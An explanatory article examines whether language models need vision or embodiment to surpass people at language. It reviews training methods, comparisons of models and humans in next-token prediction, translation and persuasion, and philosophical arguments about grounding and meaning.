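# Whether language models need vision or embodiment to reach superhuman language ability

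## The question and the two views of it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Such programs run chatbots like ChatGPT, and they get most of their ability from writing such as web pages, books, papers and computer code. Text is one modality, or kind of input or output. Other modalities include images, video, sound and robot movements, and many current models handle some of them. Researchers disagree about whether a model needs any of these other modalities to surpass skilled people at language, and about whether they matter for some other reason.

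A language model trained on every written description of a sunset, but no pictures of one, could state that the sun reddens as it sinks, because thousands of writers have said so. It could also explain the cause (light from a low sun crosses more air and loses more of its blue on the way) and translate a poem about sunsets. Its lack of vision might never show in its writing. Or it might make mistakes about details that nobody writes down because every reader has seen them, such as which corner of a west-facing room goes dark first.

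The computer scientist Andrew Ng uses almost the same case in a letter, *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*. He writes that a model has never seen a sunrise but was trained on enough text about sunrises to describe one persuasively. He estimates that a child might hear 100 million words by the age of ten, while GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, learned from about 500 billion, or 5,000 times as many. Ng still thinks that text alone gives an impoverished picture of the world.

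### How a model learns from text and from pictures

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic in which earlier tokens alter the vectors of later ones. The last layer produces a probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that this token would have had a slightly higher probability. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) likens the procedure to autocomplete. Developers repeat it over billions or trillions of tokens, without ever telling the model what a sunset or a noun is,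 and call this long first stage pretraining.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, define it as 2^L, where L is the model's average loss over many tokens. The loss on each token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses would be 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average would be 2, and the perplexity would be 4. The model would be as unsure as if it had been picking among four equally likely tokens each time. The average loss cannot reach zero, because a writer could nearly always have gone on in more than one way. Its lowest possible value is the Shannon entropy of language.

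Engineers cut an image into square patches so that a language model can process it. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each of the 256 patches into a vector of the same length as a text token's. These vectors go before the accompanying text in the sequence, so the model can use them when it processes the text, just as it uses earlier words. Most models first run the patches through a vision encoder, a separate network for images. Others skip the encoder and map the raw pixels to vectors in one simple step. Some developers instead represent the image with codes from a fixed list, which lets a model produce images in the same way as it produces words.

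When a model receives pictures as plain vectors, researchers usually compute the loss on text tokens only, and *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does the same. The model never has to predict the picture, so a photograph of a sunset changes the parameters only through its effect on the prediction of words.

Developers can add vision late or early. To add it late, they connect a separately trained vision encoder to a finished language model with a small adapter, then train the combination a little further. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as grafting and contrasts it with native multimodal models, which learn all their modalities together from scratch. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a shift in the field towards including vision from the beginning, with Gemini and Llama 4 among its examples.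 It argues that grafting forces rich visual signals into a representation space already shaped by language.

The point in training at which images are introduced affects at least a model's visual ability. When Brown and colleagues withheld images for the first 25 to 75 per cent of training, while keeping the total number of image examples the same, the models were clearly worse at answering questions about pictures. It is less clear whether the timing also affects reasoning. A forum post, *Gemini will bring the next big timeline update*, conjectures that it does. It argues that a grafted encoder "only adds eyes or ears or gears", while training on everything at once might let a model extract new ways of solving problems from the pictures. The post's evidence was little more than one small DeepMind model.

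How a model acquires vision also limits what its performance can prove. A grafted model that writes superbly learned nearly all of that skill from text, because it had the skill before it was trained on images. When a natively multimodal model writes superbly, only a comparison with a matching text-only model would show what the images contributed.

### What "superhuman" could mean

Superhuman language ability means doing better than skilled people at a stated language task. Which task makes a great deal of difference, and people who argue about this often leave it unstated. At least three readings are in use:

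- (a) Prediction: the model predicts the next token of ordinary text better than people do.
- (b) Command of language itself: the model does better than good editors, translators and stylists at grammar, translation and style.
- (c) Expert performance through text: the model does better than experts at anything that people can ask and answer in text, whether a proof, a diagnosis from a written case history or advice about a leaking roof.

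Models evidently don't need sight to surpass people at next-token prediction, since Shlegeris and colleagues found that even some quite small text-only models do so. Command of language requires more than prediction. Someone translating a poem about a sunset, for example, has to choose between near-synonyms for red. But earlier translators have published thousands of such choices, so text could well be enough here too.

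Expert performance seems most likely to suffer without sight. Suppose a painter asks which pigments to mix for the strip of sky just above the horizon, ten minutes after sunset, in dusty air. The question and answer are both text, but painters may never have written down the facts needed to answer it well. The answer to "does it need vision?" could therefore be no for (a), probably not for (b) and sometimes for (c), so a result on one reading should not count as a result on another.

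### How the argument started

GPT-3 started the present round of the debate. It had 175 billion parameters and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argued that making the model larger had worked even though it learned from "a single impoverished modality". OpenAI's own paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), was more guarded. It lists among the limitations of large language models that they have no grounding in other domains of experience, such as video or physical interaction, and so lack a large amount of context about the world. Grounding here means a connection between words and the things they are about. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) goes further and denies that a coherent story from GPT-3 shows any grasp of what the story means.

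Leo Gao's blog post *Building AGI Using Language Models* (August 2020) made an early and very direct case for text. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine able to learn and understand anything a human can.) Gao was a member of EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective that was trying to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. His argument starts from the loss, the measure of a model's prediction error. Grammar and spelling account for most of the loss, and fine points of meaning or logic hardly change it. But once a model has grammar nearly right, it can lower the loss further only by getting the finer things right, first staying on topic, then avoiding contradiction, then modelling how people behave and how the world works. A model whose loss reached the Shannon entropy of text, the lowest value possible, would write text that no one could tell from a human's. Gao took GPT-3 as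 a sign that greater size alone would keep lowering the loss towards that limit, and he concluded that a better language model entails a better world model, an internal representation of how things are and what happens next.

Gao grants in a footnote that a large enough image model could learn the same things about the world, but he says this would probably cost several orders of magnitude more because images convey complex ideas much less densely than text. The agent he sketches therefore reasons only in text, and an input module converts camera images and screenshots into written summaries, such as a sentence describing a sunset.

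He acknowledges that the weak point is the assumption that larger models will develop better world models, and he says nobody knows how close to the entropy floor a model must come. Near that floor, he expects a model to understand the world about as well as the average person on the internet. That would satisfy reading (a) and perhaps much of (b), but it falls short of beating experts.

In his second post, *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (2021), Gao is more favorable to visual data. He still thinks language should be the focus, but he argues that images and video can help because they narrow down what the world must have been like to produce the data, a property he calls resolution.

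Other researchers had meanwhile split along similar lines. In October 2020 a group from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3, and Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, summarised the meeting. Most participants expected multimodal models to spread and to be able to do more kinds of things. Some suspected that the main gain would be speed, since the interaction between modalities might give a stronger learning signal than any one of them alone. Some remarked that no single extra modality could be critical to language use, given that people differ in the senses they have. A few said that GPT-3 was multimodal already, because prose, data tables and computer code are different kinds of data. (That last argument stretches the word a long way.)

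### The means view and the intrinsic view

On the means view, other modalities matter only so far as they improve a model's command of language. If a billion photographs would improve a model's answers more than the same money spent on text, the developer should buy the photographs. The view rests partly on a belief that writing already contains most of what people know, including what they know about sights such as sunsets. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in the interview *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that compresses text really well learns some representation of the process that produced it. The view also draws support from a bet that superhuman language ability can come first, because a system that out-thinks every expert in text could presumably help to design whatever sensors and robotic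 hands it turned out to need.

On the intrinsic view, seeing and acting matter in their own right, whatever they do for language. A model that wrote flawlessly about knots but could not untie one would lack something important. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* makes a strong case for this view, arguing that any complete definition of general intelligence must include problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car or preparing food. The essay calls for researchers to start from embodiment (having a body, real or simulated, through which a system perceives and acts), not for more image data, and it objects to gluing modalities together. *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (2024) makes a milder case based on usefulness, arguing that language does not capture the physical world in all its detail and that robotics, self-driving cars and science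 could draw directly on the information in video.

People who hold the two views can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether to train models on images. Suppose a trial found that training on images did not change a model's language ability. That would be a reason to stop using images on the means view, but it would be irrelevant on the intrinsic view, because the model could now look at an X-ray. Chip Huyen gives both kinds of reason in her overview, *Multimodality and Large Multimodal Models (LMMs)* (2023), writing that many uses in healthcare, robotics and retail are impossible without modalities other than text, and that data from those modalities can also improve a model's performance.

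Writers on both sides tend to conflate three claims. The first is that modalities other than text are necessary, so that no text-only model could reach superhuman language ability. This is the strongest claim and the easiest to refute, because a single text-only model that reached that level would disprove it. The second is that other modalities are helpful, so that a model gets further with them, or reaches the same level sooner or more cheaply. Testing this requires a controlled comparison, because a model trained with pictures has usually had extra captions and computing as well. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether blank padding replaced the pictures. The third claim is that other modalities are valuable in themselves. No language benchmark can settle this, because it depends on what people want AI for.

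Arguments often shift from one claim to another through the way they define a term. *Embodiment is indispensable for AGI* defines AGI as a system at least as good as a human in every respect. That includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test Steve Wozniak proposed, so AGI requires a body by definition. The essay acknowledges that its answer depends on this definition, but showing that making coffee takes a body doesn't show that language ability does. OpenAI's remark about missing context is a good reason to expect that images would help, but it supports the claim that they are necessary only if someone shows that text cannot supply that context.

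How much this matters in practice depends partly on the path of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If AI systems speed up AI research before they do much physical work, ability in text and code matters first, and the means view looks strong. If growth comes from automating work across the whole economy, vision and movement matter from the start.

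## Where models' language ability stands against people's

A model that outperforms people can rule out a need for images only if it learned from text alone, so each comparison has to be checked for both the result and the model's training data. The clearest evidence on both points comes from next-token prediction and has been available since 2022.

### Predicting the next token

Before then, some people thought humans were well ahead. In a 2020 talk on GPT-3, Steve Omohundro gave human perplexity as about 12, against 20.5 for the model. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to an earlier study in which people had rated how human various sentences looked. The figure came from fitting a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extending it far past the data. Shlegeris's group rejected it and built two online games to compare people and models directly.

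In the simpler game, players guessed a random passage from a collection of web pages one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. Sixty people, drawn from the lab's staff and advisers and from a Facebook group, made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3 got 56 per cent on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice hardly helped. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, over roughly five hours of play, and still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

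Having to guess fragments of words may have put the players at a disadvantage. When the researchers kept only the 62 per cent of tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because the fragments had confused people or because the filter had removed rare names, which models know unusually well.

The other game estimated human perplexity, which is harder to measure because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Players saw a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by GPT-2, and chose odds between them. Those odds are enough to calculate a probability. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and a player judged the two wrong ones to be half and a quarter as likely as the right one. The three ratios add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75, and since probabilities must sum to 1, the player's probability for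 the right token is 1/1.75, or about 57 per cent. With a real vocabulary, the researchers sampled only wrong tokens to which GPT-2 gave a high probability, and weighted each ratio according to how often GPT-2 would generate that token.

The 54 players of this game scored worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. This result is weaker evidence than the guessing game's because players had only 11 odds to choose from, some found the scoring hard to follow, and the method heavily penalises overconfidence.

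*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises a different doubt, that models may win because they store more general knowledge than people do. It also points out that a good predictor can still be poor at planning. Both are good reasons not to treat the result as proof of better writing. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, and GPT-2 was better than people at prediction but plainly worse at writing. Neither doubt affects the question about vision, because GPT-3 got whatever knowledge it used to win from text.

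### Translation and command of language

Translation offers the best human evidence on command of language, because people do it professionally and other professionals can mark their work. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on one round of the yearly competition run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The round included 60 systems and used human judges for 16 language pairs. The source texts were deliberately difficult and included opinion columns, social media threads, fiction and transcribed speech. For most pairs, the judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Professional translators also translated the texts for 15 of the pairs, and the judges scored their versions alongside the mach
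translations.

The human version reached the top cluster, a leading group that statistical tests separated from everything below it, in only six of those 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 of 16, and in ten of those it matched or beat the human translator. Some of the judges' average scores were:

| Translation | Human | Best machine | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 85.0 |
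| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 88.1 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 73.6 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 79.3 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | people did not score it |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | people did not score it |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 56.8 |

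Machines overtook people at translation quite recently. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined the WMT rounds in which experts annotated the human translation as if it were another system. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 it ranked first in none of three, and one of the two human translations into German ranked ninth of 19.

Kim and colleagues found at least one annotated error in 19 to 87 per cent of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. Kocmi and colleagues note that WMT's translators are professionals, but that their work doesn't necessarily go through the rounds of revision that a sworn translation or a published novel would. A system that beats them has beaten competent commercial work, which is a much lower standard than the best living translator could reach with a month to work.

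The marking also has weaknesses. One person judged all the Czech to German output, and the 39 people who judged English to Chinese agreed rather poorly with one another (a correlation of 0.23 on the passages they all marked). Fiction got the highest scores of any domain, perhaps because judges looking for errors will reward a translation without any, even if it has lost the author's voice. These scores measure the quality of prose less well than any other part of command of language.

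Automatic judges can't fill that gap yet. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for nearly every WMT25 pair on automatic measures but did considerably worse with human judges. Its developers had trained it using automatic measures of the same general kind. A more recent result should therefore be read with caution. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model acting as judge gave the best average rank to human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, and placed people translating from scratch in the middle of the table. This might mean that careful editors still improve on the best machines, or that the judge gives higher scores to translations that stay close to the source sentence, as corrected machine drafts do. Only human scores can settle which, and WMT (2026) plans to have people evaluate the systems again.

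Analysing language is a separate skill from using it. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large Linguistic Models*, call the skill of analysis metalinguistic ability. To show it, a model has to analyse language data as a linguist would. They argue that models have become good enough to make complex tests of this ability worthwhile. A model's score on such a test would be superhuman only if it exceeded the scores of trained linguists working on the same material.

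### Persuasion

Expert performance through text covers almost everything people do at a desk, but few of these tasks have been used to compare models and people fairly. Persuasion has had an unusually good comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured the shift against a control group who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

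The human opponents included 87 people who had done best in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters. All the debaters had at least reached the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policies, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points on average. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.6 points more than the tournament winners did. Forty-three debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but still shifted opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did. Across the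 first two experiments, no person's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

The AI's lead depended on speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to zero, making it about as persuasive as a world-class debater with coaching.

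In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate money to Save the Children. The canvassers had to type, which put them at a disadvantage because they normally talk to people in person at their doors. The result applies to written persuasion and may not carry over to persuasion in person.

### What a win proves about vision

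GPT-3 beat people at prediction without being trained on images, so superhuman prediction doesn't require that training. The persuasion result doesn't show whether vision matters, because Hackenburg and colleagues used versions of Claude, ChatGPT, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all of which accept images. Training on images could have increased the models' persuasiveness, reduced it or made no difference.

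The experiment makes a large visual contribution look unlikely, because the AI's advantage over the debaters came from how much information it could produce in a minute. That explains the advantage, but not how the AI became good enough to match champions at human speed.

When a text-only model does worse than people, the result is weaker evidence about whether models need vision than when it does better. The model might fall short because it lacks vision, but it might equally have too few parameters or too little training text in the right language.

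In translation the best machine was usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is natively multimodal, so most of the headline results can't show whether a text-only model could do as well. DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence because it accepts only text. The judges rated it clearly above the human translator for English to Chinese, Czech to German and English to Russian, though the Czech to German result rests on a single judge. If DeepSeek-V3 also learned only from text, as its design suggests, then vision and embodiment aren't necessary to surpass professional commercial translation in those three pairs. But it scored about ten points below the human translator into Japanese and more than 20 below into Egyptian Arabic, so it isn't a superhuman translator in general.

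### Text-only models near the frontier

Two Chinese model families show how far developers have taken this approach in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pair of language models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model with 744 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The pretraining data it describes includes web pages, computer code, and mathematical and scientific text from web pages, books and papers. The GLM developers built a separate model for images, described in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), that reads screenshots and tables together with text when it researches a report.

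DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 are the best candidates for strong text-only models, though a developer's description of a "language model" trained on web pages and books doesn't rule out images in the training data.

By their developers' accounts, GLM-5 and DeepSeek's larger model came close to the leading multimodal models at text. Zhipu reported in February 2026 that, across eight tests of reasoning, coding and acting as an agent, GLM-5 was comparable on average to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and better than Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5 was also roughly level with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. DeepSeek reported that its model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. On public agent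 tests, it was level with Kimi-K2.6, the successor to a model that learned from text and images together.

The tests include Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists in many subjects. DeepSeek reported that V4 scored marginally higher than other open models on it and on two similar tests of academic knowledge, but lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exam works well for comparing models with one another but much less well for comparing them with people, because no one is an expert in all its subjects and so there is no obvious human score to beat. Its questions also have short, checkable answers, so a model could do well on it and still give poor advice on a practical problem such as a leaking roof.

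It is tempting to read the gap of three to six months as the most that images could be worth. But DeepSeek and its rivals differ in many other ways, and several of these could hide or imitate an effect of images:

- Computing power. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to about 10^25 for the larger DeepSeek-V4 and 7 × 10^24 for GLM-5. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the figures needed for the same sum. If they used much more, a text-only model that nearly keeps up is doing better than it looks.
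- Data quality. Zhipu trained special classifiers to pick out web pages rich in uncommon knowledge, and collected 28 per cent more distinct code than before. Choices like these could easily outweigh whatever a few billion pictures contribute.
- Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek made V4 by training specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then teaching a single student from all of them. If any teacher along the way had learned from images, a student that has never processed one could still pick up some of the benefit through the teacher's text.

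Of these, distillation most complicates the claim that vision or embodiment is necessary, because it blurs what counts as text-only. Model-written text is now common on the web, and some of it comes from multimodal models, so a 2026 model can hardly avoid training on it. GPT-3 and the GPT-Neo models avoid the problem because they came out before multimodal chatbots. For newer models, it is safe to conclude only that a model can reach near-frontier performance in text without processing images itself. Researchers have done matched training runs with and without images, but mostly on much smaller models.

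### Where people are still ahead

In WMT25, human translators were clearly the best at translating into Icelandic, Estonian, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic, and from Japanese into Chinese. Most of this has little to do with vision or embodiment. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers and so relatively little text. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to drift into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, as one would expect of models trained on far more of it. The systems' translations into Maasai were nearly unusable and often came out in Swahili, but the human translation also scored under 10 out of 100. Training on more text in these languages would be the obvious thing to try before adding images.

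Speech was the hardest domain in the competition, so it looks like a stronger case for needing the senses, but Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to errors in the automatic transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations into Russian scored 94.8 on fiction and 77.0 on speech. Human translators also did worse on speech. Their translation into Estonian, the best entry for that language, scored 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech.

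In specialised tests in the same round, leading systems also had trouble with non-standard input, technical terms and grammatical gender. Choosing the right gender sometimes depends on seeing or hearing the speaker. If someone in a video says "I was tired", a Russian translator has to choose a masculine or feminine verb. Anyone watching could probably choose correctly, while a reader of the transcript would have to guess. But the missing information is a fact about this particular speaker, and a note in the transcript would supply it. Such cases show that a system may need to see or hear the material it is working on, but not that it needed sensory experience to learn what the words mean.

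None of these contests tested much knowledge of how things look, feel or fit together. The translators worked on columns, threads, stories and talk, and the debaters argued about ten policies that people write about at length. A model could win every contest and still give bad advice to the painter mixing colours for a sunset. A test of this would need to put questions from the daily work of painters and plumbers to both models and people working in those trades.

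## Whether words can mean anything to a system that has never perceived

DeepSeek-V3 translated better than professionals in three language pairs, but a sceptic can still deny that it understood any of the text. The most ambitious argument that language needs the senses starts from this denial. According to this argument, words have meaning only through a connection with the world, and text doesn't contain that connection, so a model trained on text alone must lack something. This lack matters for superhuman language ability only if it would show in the model's writing, which is a separate question.

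### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters, so the learner never connects any of them to a thing in the world. He thought programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules were stuck in the same way. People can interpret the programs' output, but *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that, in Harnad's view, its meaning is parasitic on the meanings in people's heads.

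Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises. The system first forms iconic representations, analogue copies of its sensory input. It reduces these to categorical representations, which keep only the features that identify something as, say, a horse. The categorical representations give meaning to a basic set of words, and combinations of those words define the rest. Someone who knows horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from a sentence. So even on Harnad's account, most words can be learned without direct experience, as long as some are learned through it. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, he calls the two routes direct (sensorimotor) and indirect (verbal) grounding.

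Harnad was writing about rule-based programs, and he hoped that neural networks would connect symbols to sensory input. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a similar problem arises for language models. A model's vectors reflect which tokens tend to occur near which others, so the model seems to relate numbers only to other numbers, much as rule-based programs relate symbols only to other symbols.

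*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known case against language models in particular. It defines form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent that a speaker uses e to convey. Understanding means working out i from e.

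Their thought experiment has two castaways, A and B, on separate islands, who chat by telegraph along an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never observed anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, because A expects little more than coherence. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, an angry bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, but the octopus has no idea what she means.

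The argument has five steps:

1. Understanding a sentence means connecting it with something outside language.
2. A language model's training text is only form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover the connection.
4. So the model doesn't learn meaning, however much text it gets.
5. Some uses of language require meaning, so a sensitive enough test will expose the model.

Bender and Koller support the claim about missing information with two further cases. In one, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any program's inputs or outputs, has to run a program. In the other, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Their point is that these tests are ridiculous because of what the training data lack.

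They also cite evidence from children. Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and English-learning infants learn Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a screen. Television supplies pictures and sound, so if it isn't enough for a child, the child also needs interaction with people. Adding photographs to a model's training data wouldn't provide that.

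*Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, sorts a learner's experience into five levels: a small collection of texts, the text of the internet, perception, embodiment, and social interaction. GPT-3 is at the second level, and a model that also trains on images and sound reaches the third. Harnad's solution requires at least perception. Bender and Koller's communicative intents seem to require the social level as well, so a multimodal model could satisfy Harnad's objection but not theirs.

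### What theorems show about learning meaning from form

Bender and Koller acknowledged that unit tests leave a gap in the Java case. Programmers write these small checks, such as "set x to 3, then assert that x equals 3", and they reveal something about what code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues worked out how much a learner could learn from an unlimited supply of such assertions.

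An idealised learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. In arithmetic, for example, the oracle confirms that 2 + 2 equals 4. The learner asks a finite number of questions about each expression and stores a representation of it. A second program then receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide without the oracle whether the expressions are equal in that context. If the program is right every time, for every language in a class, the learner counts as having emulated the meanings in that class. The oracle gives the learner an advantage, since ordinary text gives only indirect evidence of the oracle's answers.

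The first theorem covers languages in which an expression has the same value wherever it appears validly, as in plain arithmetic. The learner succeeds in these languages by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and using the oracle to find the first one equal to the expression it is studying. That string's position in the order serves as the representation, so two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value.

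In the second theorem, the learner fails. The languages consist of short Python programs that check whether a number n is smaller than M. M has the same value throughout a language, but the programs never state it, and it can be any natural number or infinity. If the learner asks about values of n up to 1,000 and finds that n is smaller than M every time, M could still be either 1,001 or infinite. These would give different results at n = 5,000, which the learner never asked about. For any finite set of questions, there is some value of M that the learner will get wrong.

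The proof is sound, but it assumes that M has no upper limit and requires the learner to make no mistakes. Merrill and colleagues note that if the numbers have a known maximum, a learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 30 questions for numbers up to a billion. A learner with eyes and hands would have the same difficulty as one with only text if it could check only one n at a time, because it could never establish that M was infinite.

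English also differs from these languages because the word "that" can refer to whatever a speaker is pointing at, while in the formal model the surrounding text fixes what an expression refers to. Merrill and colleagues expect such features to make learning harder, but say they have proved nothing about natural languages. Their formal model also leaves out anything that text might reveal by means other than assertions. The theorem shows that assertions can be insufficient in principle, but it gives little reason to expect a language model trained on trillions of tokens to fail at a particular task.

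A year later, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more hopeful result about entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation in which x is true. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

The simplest version of the proof assumes that speakers pick sentences at random from all those they believe. After "I have two cats", such a speaker is exactly as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat "I have two cats", because both are true. If a sentence x could be true while another sentence y was false, speakers in that situation could repeat x but would never add y, so the text xy would be rarer than the text xx. Therefore x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx), where p is the probability of a text.

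Nobody talks like that, so the main theorem uses Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of producing it. If $ marks the end of a text, x entails y exactly when:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side makes the same comparison with y in place of x. Repeating y gives the listener no new information, so the right side reflects only the effort of saying it. If the two sides are equal, y adds no information after x either, so x already implied y. A further theorem extends the principle to every relation of meaning, provided that differences in meaning affect what people write, but it gives no method for extracting those relations.

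All this assumes an ideal model that has every probability exactly right. Testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly GPT-3's training data, and testing it between ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as many. Neural models can estimate the probability of sentences they haven't met, but Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen doubted that they would estimate p(yy) well, because people rarely repeat themselves word for word. The method worked to some extent in a toy language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world.

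In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried the entailment test on real text-only models, including GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The models' probabilities separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance. On the broad test sets, models that predicted text better also separated the sentences better. But the test worked in the opposite direction to the one predicted, because entailed sentences were more likely than the theory allowed. This seems to be because people are more redundant than Gricean speakers, who avoid saying what already follows from their earlier sentences. In samples of books, news, reviews and other writing, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five before them, far more than Gricean speakers would produce.

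This is good evidence against the claim that form carries no usable information about meaning. Trained only on prediction, these models learned to track entailment, which depends on what sentences mean, even though the theorists had misjudged how people write. But entailment is a relation between sentences. A learner could get every entailment involving "coconut" right and still be unable to find a coconut on a beach, so Bender and Koller could accept this result and still say that the model lacks the connection they care about.

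### Replies about what meaning requires

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that a concept's meaning is its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts, so meaning doesn't require a connection with something outside language. People understand "justice", which refers to no object, and "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing that exists. "Postage stamp" does refer to things, but people would still understand the term if a country issued stamps of clear glass, or stamps that people paid for and tracked online, because someone would still be paying for a stamp to get a letter delivered. On this view, text records many relations between concepts because people used their concepts to write it.

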